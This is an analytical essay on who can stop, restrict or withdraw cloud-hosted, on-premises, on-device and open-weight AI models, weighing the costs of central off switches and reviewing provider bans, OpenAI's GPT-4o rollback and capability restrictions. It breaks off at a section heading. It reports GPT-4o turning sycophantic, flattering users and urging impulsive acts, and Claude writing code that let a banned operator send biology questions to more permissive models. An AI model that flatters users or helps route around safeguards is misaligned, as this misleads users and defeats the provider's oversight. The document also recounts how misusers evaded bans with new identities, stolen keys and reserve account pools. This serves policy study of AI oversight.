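# Who Holds the Off Switch for Cloud-Hosted, On-Device and Open-Weight AI

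## What an off switch is in each form of deployment

Revocation power is the practical ability to stop, restrict or alter an AI system after others have begun to use it. A company that discovers a dangerous fault in its model may want to stop every copy immediately. A hospital that relies on the model has reason to worry that someone else can stop it. Who holds this power depends mainly on where the model runs and who has a copy. Whether the model would resist being shut down is a separate question.

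### Where a model runs and who has a copy

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which contain what the model has learned. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers or actions. The file can sit on an ordinary computer. For example, in May 2026 The Verge, quoted in beSpacific's *Chrome’s AI features may be hogging 4GB of your computer storage* (2026), described a 4-gigabyte file named weights.bin that Google's Chrome browser was installing on users' machines.

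Anyone with an open-weight model's file and enough hardware can run it, but for large models the hardware is harder to get. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta lets people download, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips even in a compressed format. Those chips cost about $200,000 in total, not including the servers around them. Some small models run on a personal computer.

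A *hosted model* runs on servers that customers reach over the internet, through an app or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). Customers never hold the model's weights. The provider, which develops the model or sells access to it, may run the servers itself or have a separate company, the host, run them.

An *on-premises model* runs on the customer's own servers under a licence. Google made its Gemini models generally available in this form in August 2025, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). That version is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or to Google.

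An *on-device model* is stored and run on a phone, computer, vehicle or other product. The file in Chrome holds one called Gemini Nano, a small Google model that does jobs such as scam detection without sending the text to a server.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, usually from a model hub such as Hugging Face. Unlike "cloud-hosted" and "on-device", the term doesn't specify where the model runs. A downloaded copy can run on a laptop, in a company's server room or on rented machines in a data centre.

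A provider can move a model from the closed forms of deployment to the open one, but not back. This asymmetry is central to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). One of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, publishes open weights itself. The *Framework* gives Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of a gradual release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access and the API followed, and Z.AI published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, Z.AI could still have withdrawn the model.

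### Five acts and the levers behind them

"Switching off" a model can mean refusing new users, ending existing users' access, changing how the model behaves, disabling copies that other people hold, or deleting those copies. These acts need not happen together.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, separates some of these acts by months when it retires a model from Bedrock, its service for renting models. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, the model first enters a "legacy" state. New customers can no longer start using it, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without activity. Active customers can keep using it, sometimes at a higher price. The end-of-life date comes at least six months after the model enters the legacy state, and requests to the model fail on or soon after that date. For models launched since September 2026, the notice is either six months or 45 days, according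 to AWS's *Model lifecycle*.

A provider can shut off a hosted model in two main ways. It can cancel an *account credential*, the key that identifies a customer, which cuts off only that customer. It can also close the *server endpoint*, the address to which requests go, which stops the model for everyone. This closure is either a suspension, from which the model may return, or a retirement, which is planned and permanent. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the documented procedures of AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found parts of such an off switch at all four. Anthropic's usage policy, for instance, provides for slowing a customer's requests, then suspending the customer, then terminating access.

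The endpoint also lets a provider change the model's behaviour without shutting the model off. The provider can add a stricter filter in front of the model or carry out a rollback, replacing a released version with an earlier one. Every user gets the change at once, whether or not they want it. One drawback of API access, according to Solaiman and colleagues, is that the model can change without notice.

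On devices, the off switch is the *update channel*, the route by which a manufacturer sends new software to products it has already sold. Google describes this process for Gemini Nano in *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). Chrome checks for a new model whenever the browser starts, downloads it in the background and replaces the old one. It can also delete the model at any moment, even while a prompt is running. Google says this happens when disk space is low, when an employer's policy disables the feature, or when a device or user has not met the eligibility criteria for 30 days. Google does not list safety recalls, though the same mechanism could carry one out. PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason* reports that if a user deletes the file, Chrome downloads it again unless the AI features are off.

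The off switch for software on a customer's own servers, if there is one, is a *licence check*, a routine that looks for valid permission before the program will run. A licence can work offline and still have an expiry date. Without a licence check, the licence can be enforced only in court. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

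The publisher of an open-weight model controls access mainly through the download page. Taking the page down stops new users from getting the model there. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, removal is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The publisher also cannot push a repair to copies already downloaded. It can offer a corrected version, but the people who hold the old one decide whether to install it.

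The remaining lever is the *legal order*. A government seldom controls the server, but it can compel the company that does. Government action was behind the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, which a later section describes. An order can only make its recipient use the control it already has, so a court can order a publisher to take down a model's download page, but the publisher still can't reach copies on other people's computers.

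### Several switches for one system

The provider, the cloud host, the device maker, the model hub, a government and the customer may each have an off switch, and these switches do different things.

Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon Bedrock show how a provider and a host divide control over a closed model. AWS explains in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that it runs each provider's models in accounts the provider cannot enter. Anthropic therefore needs AWS to close an endpoint on Bedrock, though it can close one on its own platform alone. The retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* apply to the platforms Anthropic operates, and AWS tells Bedrock customers that only AWS's dates apply on Bedrock. AWS retired Claude 3 Haiku in its main US regions on 10 September 2026 and set 27 November as the date for Canada. Contracts can return some control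 to the provider. For example, OpenAI's retirement terms, including its exceptions for safety or compliance, apply to GPT-6.1 Sol even on Bedrock.

An open-weight model rented from a cloud host is the clearest mixed case. Bedrock added DeepSeek V3.2, Z.AI's GLM 4.7, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and three other models in February 2026, as AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). By the end of September, AWS had moved GLM 4.7 into its legacy state, with an end date of 30 March 2027. Requests to Llama 3.1 405B on Bedrock have failed since 7 July 2026.

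For a business that rented Llama from AWS, that date had the same effect as the retirement of a closed model. A business with its own copy lost nothing. Unlike a user of a closed model, the renter can obtain the same weights and run them elsewhere, but it has to buy or rent the eight chips. If it rents them, the cloud company can close its account and stop the machines, though the customer can start again somewhere else with the same file.

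Some copies of an open-weight model can still be switched off. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a developer who hosts a model can monitor it, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update the safeguards and discontinue it, but loses each of these controls "with respect to that copy" once someone downloads the weights. Many users never download the weights, so Tse and colleagues treat distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy the models as the main remaining points of control after release.

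The customer also has an easily overlooked off switch, since an organisation can stop using a model in any of the four forms if it knows where the model is. Finding out takes some work in a large company, where staff may have set up models on their own. AWS's guidance for customers that want to restrict DeepSeek models across their organisation includes searching activity logs for models with "deepseek" in their labels or file locations.

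### A withdrawal on a Friday evening

Suppose a provider has built a model called Heron, which it serves from its own servers and through a cloud host. A factory runs Heron on an offline machine, under a licence with no expiry date. A phone maker has built it into a handset. The weights are also on a model hub. The provider then learns that a certain phrasing makes Heron give dangerous instructions for handling chemicals, and decides to withdraw it everywhere.

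The provider's engineers close the endpoint on their own servers, and within minutes every request to it fails. Customers who have arranged a failover, an automatic switch to a substitute model, keep working, while the others have an outage. The provider still has the weights and can bring Heron back on Monday if it finds a fix. The shutdown does not undo anything Heron has already done or withdraw any instructions it gave that afternoon.

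To shut down a copy of the model running on another company's cloud, the provider has to call the cloud host, because the provider's own staff cannot reach that copy. An ordinary retirement customarily comes with six months' notice. In an emergency, whether the host acts the same night depends on the contract's emergency terms and on who answers the call.

The phone maker is a third company with its own engineers and its own customers to keep satisfied. If it agrees, it prepares an over-the-air update that removes Heron or replaces it with an older model. Phones that are online may lose Heron that night. A phone that is switched off keeps Heron until its owner turns it on and it connects to a network, and a phone that never connects again keeps it permanently.

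The provider cannot remotely stop the model at the factory. It can only send a warning and ask someone there to stop the machine. Google says it cannot remotely shut down the air-gapped version of its product, though it manages the software of the connected version, DataCentreNews UK reports. This is a selling point for buyers who fear a foreign cut-off, but it also means the faulty model at the factory keeps running through Friday's night shift.

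Last, the provider deletes Heron's page on the hub. Downloads from that page stop at once. Copies on other sites remain, as do derivative models, which other people have made by modifying Heron's weights and may have uploaded under different names. The hub can search for these and remove them over the following days. Copies already on private machines keep working, and the provider cannot count them because, as Ansari points out, no shared system monitors models running on consumers' own computers. If a government steps in on Saturday, it can hurry the cloud host, the phone maker and the hub, and it can order the factory to stop, but it cannot send an order to people nobody has identified.

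The table covers the five acts for each of the four forms, with the rented open-weight model in its own row. "Holder" means whoever has a given copy.

| Form | Refuse new users | End existing access | Change behaviour | Disable copies | Delete copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Provider or host, at once | Provider or host, at once | Provider or host, for all users | Customers have none | Customers have none |
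| On-premises, no connection | Provider stops selling licences | Customer; licence expiry, if any | Customer, by installing an update | Customer; licence check, if any | Customer |
| On-device | Device or software maker | Maker, as devices connect | Maker, as devices connect | Maker, as devices connect | Maker, as devices connect; owner, though the file may return |
| Open-weight, downloaded | Publisher or hub, on that site only | Holder | Holder | Holder | Holder |
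| Open-weight, rented from a cloud host | Host | Host | Host | Host, its own copy only | Host, its own copy only |

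## The case for and against a central off switch, in theory

If the provider withdraws Heron, some people who would have received dangerous instructions don't get them, but many other customers lose a tool they relied on for harmless work. Supporters of central control give more weight to the first effect, and critics to the second. They also disagree about the facts: how easily a wrongdoer can turn to another model, how quickly an ordinary customer can, and how often the holder of the switch will use it for something other than safety.

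### Keeping a model within its developer's reach

*Structured access* means letting people use a model without giving them a copy of it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compares it to a keycard that opens some rooms of a building. A developer who publishes the model file lets people copy the model as well as use it, and cannot publish only the part that serves good purposes. Microsoft researchers tried a partial release with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to get text out of it. Users who found a substitute for that code online could use the full chatbot.

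Open weights come with "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. This matters more if developers can't foresee a model's effects, and Shevlane doubts that they can, partly because the effects depend on things that change later, such as what other tools exist and how many people want to misuse them. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can observe the effects and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

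Keeping a model's weights private limits researchers, as well as businesses that want to adapt the model. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, consider other ways to pursue the aims of open source. In one, described by Shevlane, outside researchers send the developer an analysis tool, and the developer runs it on the private model and returns the results.

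In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) turn the general case for control into a procedure. They assume that testing before release will miss some dangers and that users will find ways to make a released model more capable. In one of their invented scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on customers' prompts. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and someone uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services.

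A *deployment correction* is a restriction that a developer places on a model after release. O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds. A developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove a capability, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. They want developers to have the milder measures ready because a full shutdown can break customers' products and, in some industries, cause deaths. A developer whose only option is a full shutdown may wait too long to act.

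Some failures happen too fast for people to meet and decide what to do. In 2012, a fault in trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour, and O'Brien and colleagues cite this as a reason to let some restrictions trigger automatically. But a trigger sensitive enough to catch a real failure early will also produce false alarms, each of which cuts off customers unnecessarily.

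An obvious objection to a central off switch is that it concentrates power in AI companies. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, perhaps through a shared hub that hosts many developers' models. He also doubts that open release spreads power as widely as people assume, because someone who downloads a model can use it freely but has no say over how others use it.

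This is a good answer to people who want a collective say over AI, but a weaker one for a customer who fears losing access to a model they use. Putting a government in charge does not help a customer who is worried about that government.

### Whether withdrawal prevents the harm

Withdrawing a model achieves little if its users can move to an equally dangerous one. O'Brien and colleagues concede that open models may catch up with a withdrawn model, making the withdrawal less effective over time. They also worry that a careful company will lose customers to a careless one.

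The usual term for what one model adds is *marginal risk*, the risk beyond what people could already do with existing models or older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a way to assess it for open models. The method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. Applied to Heron's chemical instructions, they might run as follows:

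1. Specify the threat. An amateur uses Heron to make a toxic gas at home.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models. The amateur might find the same instructions in a library or through a search engine.
3. Analyse the existing defences. Chemical suppliers may check who is buying.
4. Gather evidence of the added risk. Testers compare how far amateurs get with Heron and without it.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that added risk. Suppliers might have to check many more products.
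6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The testers may have been more skilled, or more cautious, than a real attacker.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk of open models. Past studies had often reached different conclusions because they covered different steps in assessing that risk. The review weakens confident claims that open models are dangerous, but it doesn't show that they are safe. It also concerns the models of early 2024, which were much less capable than today's.

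OpenAI reasoned in a similar way before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. It trained a version of the model to carry out malicious tasks, tested it and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that this standard is a "moving target" because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5%, every developer could call its own contribution small, but the total risk would have grown by about 63%.

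If Heron adds little to what other models offer, switching it off prevents little harm, for the same reason that publishing its weights causes little. A company cannot consistently call an open release harmless because equivalent models exist and then claim a large safety benefit for withdrawing a similar hosted model.

Critics of central control also propose making society better at withstanding misuse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also co-wrote the marginal-risk paper, argue for this kind of resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They prefer it to non-proliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce and leave everyone relying on a few companies whose failure would affect them all. Defences outside the model keep working whichever model an attacker uses.

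Resilience takes time to build, though, and an off switch may provide some of that time. Some defences also rely on control points. Özcan and colleagues want stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and Shevlane likens that screening to structured access, because a laboratory decides whose orders to print. In that case, resilience moves the point of control from the AI company to the DNA supplier.

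### The bargaining power of a supplier

A customer that builds its work around one model gives the provider power over it. Economists call the use of such power a *hold-up*, in which one party waits until the other has committed and then demands better terms.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains the idea with a printing press. The owner installs it for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 to pay off the investment. The only other interested publisher would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the owner has about $2,000 a day at risk, because the first publisher can plead hard times and push the price down to almost $3,500.

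The owner of a press can also demand better terms from a publisher by threatening to remove it. A newspaper has to come out the next day, so the threat is credible even if removing the press would break the contract and a court would eventually forbid it. Klein and colleagues observe that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally don't. A book can be delayed, and a printer almost anywhere can produce it. By the same logic, a hospital that uses a model to sort urgent cases is more vulnerable to its provider than a company that uses one to draft brochures.

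Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, calls the underlying condition *asset specificity*. An investment is specific if it loses value when used elsewhere. A buyer may have many bidders before signing a contract and very few at renewal, because by then it has made investments specific to one of them. Some of that investment builds up unnoticed as staff learn on the job. For an AI customer, these investments would include prompts adjusted to how one model behaves, tests written around its typical errors and employees who know when to distrust it.

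One solution is to own the asset, and another is to sign a long-term contract. Running an open-weight model on one's own machines is fairly close to owning the press. Williamson also mentions designing a product to need fewer specialised investments, which makes it perform somewhat worse. For instance, a customer could avoid features that only one provider offers.

Providers have reasons not to abuse their position. Klein and colleagues themselves expect a supplier to behave well when its future business is worth more than what it could gain by exploiting a customer once. Strictly speaking, this incentive fails if both sides know when the relationship will end, although a company with a valuable name still has its reputation to lose. Reputation also offers little protection against a cut-off ordered by a government, since the provider did not choose it.

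Economists have argued for decades over the best-known example of a hold-up. In Klein and colleagues' account, Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors, charged high prices under its contract and refused to build plants next to General Motors' own, until General Motors bought the rest of the company in 1926. Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, calls this account "factually incorrect". Klein (2009), in *Asset Specificity and Holdups*, accepts that Fisher did build its new plants of 1922–24 beside General Motors' assembly facilities. But he argues that a hold-up could still have happened, because a company can threaten to withhold an investment without carrying out the threat. He adds that a hold-up may waste little, even though one side gets more of the money.

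The wider theory has better support than this one case. Williamson cites a count of more than 800 empirical tests of transaction cost economics by 2006 and describes the results as broadly favourable. The results are good reason to expect that dependence will shape how companies buy AI, but they do not show how often AI providers will exploit that dependence.

### When a government controls the supplier

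Farrell and Newman (2019) make a related argument about states in *Weaponized Interdependence*. Businesses build international networks for efficiency. New members tend to join where others already are, so traffic concentrates in a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can cut off its adversaries (the *chokepoint effect*) or watch what passes through (the *panopticon effect*).

Their leading case is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system through which banks send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The United States and its allies could use it both to gather information and to exclude other countries' banks. The internet similarly let the United States monitor other people's traffic, but gave it no comparable power to exclude. Many of the hubs were on American soil, but the government lacked the legal means to make companies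 cut other countries off. To create a chokepoint, a state therefore needs both jurisdiction over the hub and institutions that can compel the company running it.

A hosted AI model could meet both conditions. It could also produce both effects at once, because deployment corrections depend on monitoring. The logs that help a provider find a would-be poisoner may also interest a government that wants to know what foreign companies are working on.

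Farrell and Newman's account of chokepoints fits AI models imperfectly. It excludes markets such as oil, where buyers have enough alternatives that no single point controls supply. AI models fall somewhere between oil and SWIFT. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a company can change models without persuading anyone else to do the same. A government gains a chokepoint over AI mainly where its companies offer something that customers cannot easily get elsewhere.

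Using a chokepoint can also weaken it. When the United States moved to exclude the Chinese company ZTE from its supply chains, China began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Political cut-offs of AI could likewise push other countries towards open weights or models of their own. If a provider later had to withdraw a model for safety reasons, the withdrawal would then reach fewer users. Anyone who values the switch for safety therefore has a reason to want limits on its other uses.

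### A simple model

A rough calculation brings the arguments together. The yearly safety value of an off switch is

P × H × c × (1 − d/T) × (1 − q)

where

- P is the chance each year of finding a serious flaw after release;
- H is the harm the flaw would cause over T days if nobody did anything;
- c is the share of the model's use that the switch can reach;
- d is the delay in days before the switch takes effect;
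- q is the share of the harm that substitute models would cause anyway.

The term 1 − d/T assumes the harm builds up evenly. If all the harm occurs before the switch takes effect, the value is zero.

On the other side is the yearly cost of dependency:

unwanted withdrawals per year × customers × daily loss per customer × days needed to find a substitute

As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance each year of finding a flaw that would do $1 billion of harm over 100 days. The switch reaches every user after two days, and no substitute model would cause the same harm. The safety value is then 0.05 × $1 billion × 1 × 0.98 × 1, or $49 million a year. If substitutes would cause 80% of the harm, the value falls to $9.8 million.

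Now suppose the provider makes one unwanted withdrawal in ten years. It has 1,000 customers, and each loses $50,000 a day until it switches, which takes ten days. The dependency cost is 0.1 × 1,000 × $50,000 × 10, or $50 million a year. If customers can switch in one day, it falls to $5 million a year.

| Harm that substitutes would cause anyway | Days customers need to switch | Safety value per year | Dependency cost per year | Balance |
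|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $49 million | $50 million | −$1 million |
| None | 1 | $49 million | $5 million | +$44 million |
| 80% | 10 | $9.8 million | $50 million | −$40.2 million |
| 80% | 1 | $9.8 million | $5 million | +$4.8 million |

With these numbers, the switch is worth having in the two cases where customers can move within a day, but not in the two where they need ten days.

The third row can occur even when good substitutes exist, because a wrongdoer and a hospital need different things from a substitute. The wrongdoer needs any model that will answer one question, and can try several in an afternoon, whereas the hospital needs one that works with its records and that its staff have tested. Wrongdoers may therefore get around a withdrawal almost at once while ordinary customers suffer its full effects. Testing a substitute beforehand can narrow this gap, because it lets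 the hospital switch faster without making the wrongdoer's search any easier.

For a downloaded open-weight model, an off switch has both a smaller safety value and a smaller dependency cost. If taking down the download page reached only a tenth of the use, the safety value in the first row would drop from $49 million to $4.9 million. Customers with their own copies would have almost no dependency cost. The share of use within reach could be larger if cloud hosts cooperate, because most large deployments run on big cloud companies' machines, as O'Brien and colleagues point out.

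### What the calculation leaves out

The formula uses a single figure for harm, but the worst cases may matter more than the typical one. Adding a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a flaw that would do $1 trillion of damage, with the other numbers as in the first row, raises the yearly safety value by $98 million, which is twice the original amount. Nobody knows whether 1 in 10,000 is too high or too low by a factor of ten. Money is also not a good measure of the catastrophes O'Brien and colleagues have in mind, which could kill several million people.

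The dependency cost also has an extreme case, because the estimate assumes each customer looks for a substitute alone, but a withdrawal sends them all looking on the same day. If the rush overloaded the remaining providers and stretched the search from ten days to thirty, the yearly cost would rise from $50 million to $150 million. Hospitals that normally help each other might also all lose the same tool at once.

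The formula counts only unwanted withdrawals, but justified ones also cost customers money. With a 5% chance of a justified withdrawal each year and ten days for customers to switch, these would add $25 million to the yearly cost, turning the near-tie in the first row into a clear loss. Milder corrections could avoid much of this expense, for example by sparing customers whose use carries little risk.

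The formula ignores losses that occur without a withdrawal. A provider may obtain a higher price just by threatening to cut a customer off. Klein and colleagues also expect customers who fear a hold-up to spend money on standby facilities and avoid otherwise worthwhile investments. The formula also ignores some benefits of open weights, such as the competition and independent research that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

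A total in dollars also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The public gets most of the safety benefit when a company withdraws its model, but the company loses revenue and perhaps customers, so it may hesitate and take longer than the engineering requires. A foreign government may care little that the switch does more good than harm worldwide if the benefits go mainly to the provider's country and the outages occur mainly in its own.

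Abuse is even harder to include in the calculation, because the rate of unwanted withdrawals depends on who holds the switch and what they stand to gain. One withdrawal in ten years might be a fair guess while a model has few users and little political importance. Once a country's hospitals and banks rely on the model, each withdrawal does more damage and the threat of one becomes more valuable, so the holder may be tempted to use the switch more often.

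## How hosted providers have used the switch for safety

Anthropic banned about 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, or roughly 3,800 a day (Anthropic, 2025). Hosted providers have also withdrawn a faulty model version and blocked particular uses of a model while leaving the rest available. The operating record contains some evidence on three terms in the formula above (delay, reach and substitutes), though much of it comes from the providers themselves.

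### Banning accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fake news sites, surveillance software and weapons design.

Anthropic found many of these through its own monitoring. In May 2026 its biology classifier, a program that screens requests for dangerous content, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Staff then investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

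Other leads came from outside the companies. A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian-run propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to a Kenyan network posting fake grassroots opinion. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the company began investigating a Cambodian scam group after a lead from WhatsApp.

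A provider can sometimes act before anyone is hurt, because people use the model while they are still preparing to do harm. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The system was still at the pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages on real targets.

In other cases the misuse ran for weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. Anthropic rarely reports both when an operation began and when it imposed the ban, so nobody can work out a typical delay from its cases.

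Even a short delay can make a ban too late. One of the ShinyHunters attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban the next morning would not help that company, although it might protect the next one. Stolen keys also complicate bans, because cancelling a key stops the attacker but interrupts service for the innocent customer who owns it until they install a new one.

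Many of the people Anthropic banned came back. The operator of the biology platform regained access within days. Within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. It had also changed its software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and the chikungunya research continued. Claude wrote much of the code for the software change, which the operator had presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

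Anthropic accuses Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of *distillation*, in this case using Claude's answers without permission to train its own models. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to this campaign. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool it already had ready.

A ban also comes too late if the user has already finished building something. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national phone networks. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's access to Claude, but the platform kept running because it uses local machines and local AI models.

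OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes similar behaviour by a probably Russian influence operation, which returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other video models. The 2026 report of the same name adds that such activity is seldom limited to one platform.

All this supports the suspicion in the previous section that wrongdoers can replace a model more easily than a hospital can. But they don't always choose the model that is hardest to take away. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to produce posts against American data centres and tariffs. The operators could presumably have run a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers, where no provider could have watched or banned them. OpenAI does not know why they didn't.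 As long as hosted models are better or more convenient, some people will misuse them in ways the provider can detect.

### What the ban figures can show

The number of banned accounts is a poor guide to the number of people misusing a model. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. The Chinese AI company Moonshot used 5,380 accounts, according to Anthropic. OpenAI counts networks instead, and a count of networks can't be converted into a count of accounts, or vice versa. It disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025.

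A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection or a wider definition of what counts. Anthropic's total also covers breaches that vary widely in seriousness. When its researchers studied malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, they had enough detail to thoroughly assess 832 accounts, which Anthropic describes as a subset of the accounts it banned in that period.

Appeals give some idea of how often bans are mistaken. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of those appealed. This is a weak measure of accuracy because a criminal with a throwaway account has little reason to appeal, an innocent user may not bother, and the company that imposed the ban also judges the appeal.

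The larger gap is that providers have no comparison group of similar operators they left alone, which makes it hard to measure what bans achieve. In one influence operation, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and hardly anyone engaged with most of those that Anthropic identified. The ban may have come before the sites could find an audience, or they might never have found one.

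Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases are notable rather than typical, and in several of them it accuses its competitors. One of the networks in OpenAI's account was spreading false claims about OpenAI. The reports can still be accurate, but the details that reflect badly on the provider deserve the most trust. A company has little reason to invent a detail like a banned biology platform being back within days.

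Outside testers could provide better evidence by opening accounts that imitate known kinds of misuse and recording how many the provider catches, and how fast. Providers could also publish the time between an account's first prohibited request and its ban, and the share of banned operators they later find again. These figures would give measured values for two terms in the formula, the delay and the reach, but they would not show how much harm a ban prevents.

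### Rolling back GPT-4o

In April 2025 the fault lay in the model rather than its users. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version became *sycophantic*. It flattered people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update.
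- **Friday 25 April:** The release was complete. Staff spent the next two days watching early use and feedback.
- **Sunday 27 April:** It had become clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI started a full rollback to the previous version. It took about 24 hours, partly to keep the service stable.

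The first repair came a little over three days after the release began, and the full repair came after about five. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollback covered all GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT, and users didn't have to install anything.

OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier, because some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But its release process had no specific test for sycophancy, the update did well on its other tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The update had also added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was part of the problem because people sometimes reward a model for agreeing with them.

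The rollback can be roughly estimated to have prevented about 93% of the harm that the sycophantic version of GPT-4o would have done if it had stayed in ChatGPT until the next major update. This assumes that the harm would have built up evenly and that the version would have stayed for 70 days instead of five. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in slightly under a year, or about one every ten weeks. The real figure could be lower, because any damage from bad advice in the first few days was already done. It could be higher if people would have come to rely more on the flattering version over time.

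This is stronger evidence than the ban figures that access can be revoked. The users were not trying to evade OpenAI and could immediately go back to the old version, so withdrawing the new one caused much less disruption than a suspension would have.

Central control also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had delivered the fault to everyone in two days, through the same channel it later used to repair the model. It made no announcement because it expected the change to be subtle. Being able to reverse a release quickly may also tempt a company to release a model despite its testers' doubts, though OpenAI does not give that as a reason for its decision. A publisher of open weights has more reason to wait because it can't recall a bad release.

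### Restricting one capability

Anthropic uses one of the milder corrections, withholding a single capability, for many biology questions on its stronger models.

In a case from May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the United States had spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models block this kind of research, so the researcher had used two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic deprecated it, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged their help to be mainly clerical. The restriction did not stop the researcher from using Claude, but it probably reduced what Claude contributed. The assessment of the models' help is Anthropic's own, and there is no record of how the project would have gone with a stronger model.

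Restrictions on one model can also push people towards other models, including those of other companies. Z.AI, the Chinese publisher of open weights, tried to use Anthropic's Fable model to improve the hacking skills of its own models. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Z.AI eventually gave up on it. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they considered the safeguards on those weaker. A restriction on one model therefore does the most good if the next-best model has a similar one.

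Anthropic has also limited the editing of earlier parts of a conversation, a function that ordinary developers may use. Companies that distil Claude want the reasoning it produces before an answer, and such edits are one way to expose it. From Fable 5.1 onwards, new API accounts cannot make these edits. Applying the rule only to new accounts should avoid breaking existing customers' software, but fraudulent accounts opened before the change may keep the function too.

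Even with better engineering, narrow restrictions may not be able to separate harmful research from legitimate research. In two further cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins for state-supported programmes. The biology classifier let most of the work through by design, because the same research can lead to a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't reliably infer a person's intentions in such fields, and that it is safest to offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

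### When the model is still in the laboratory

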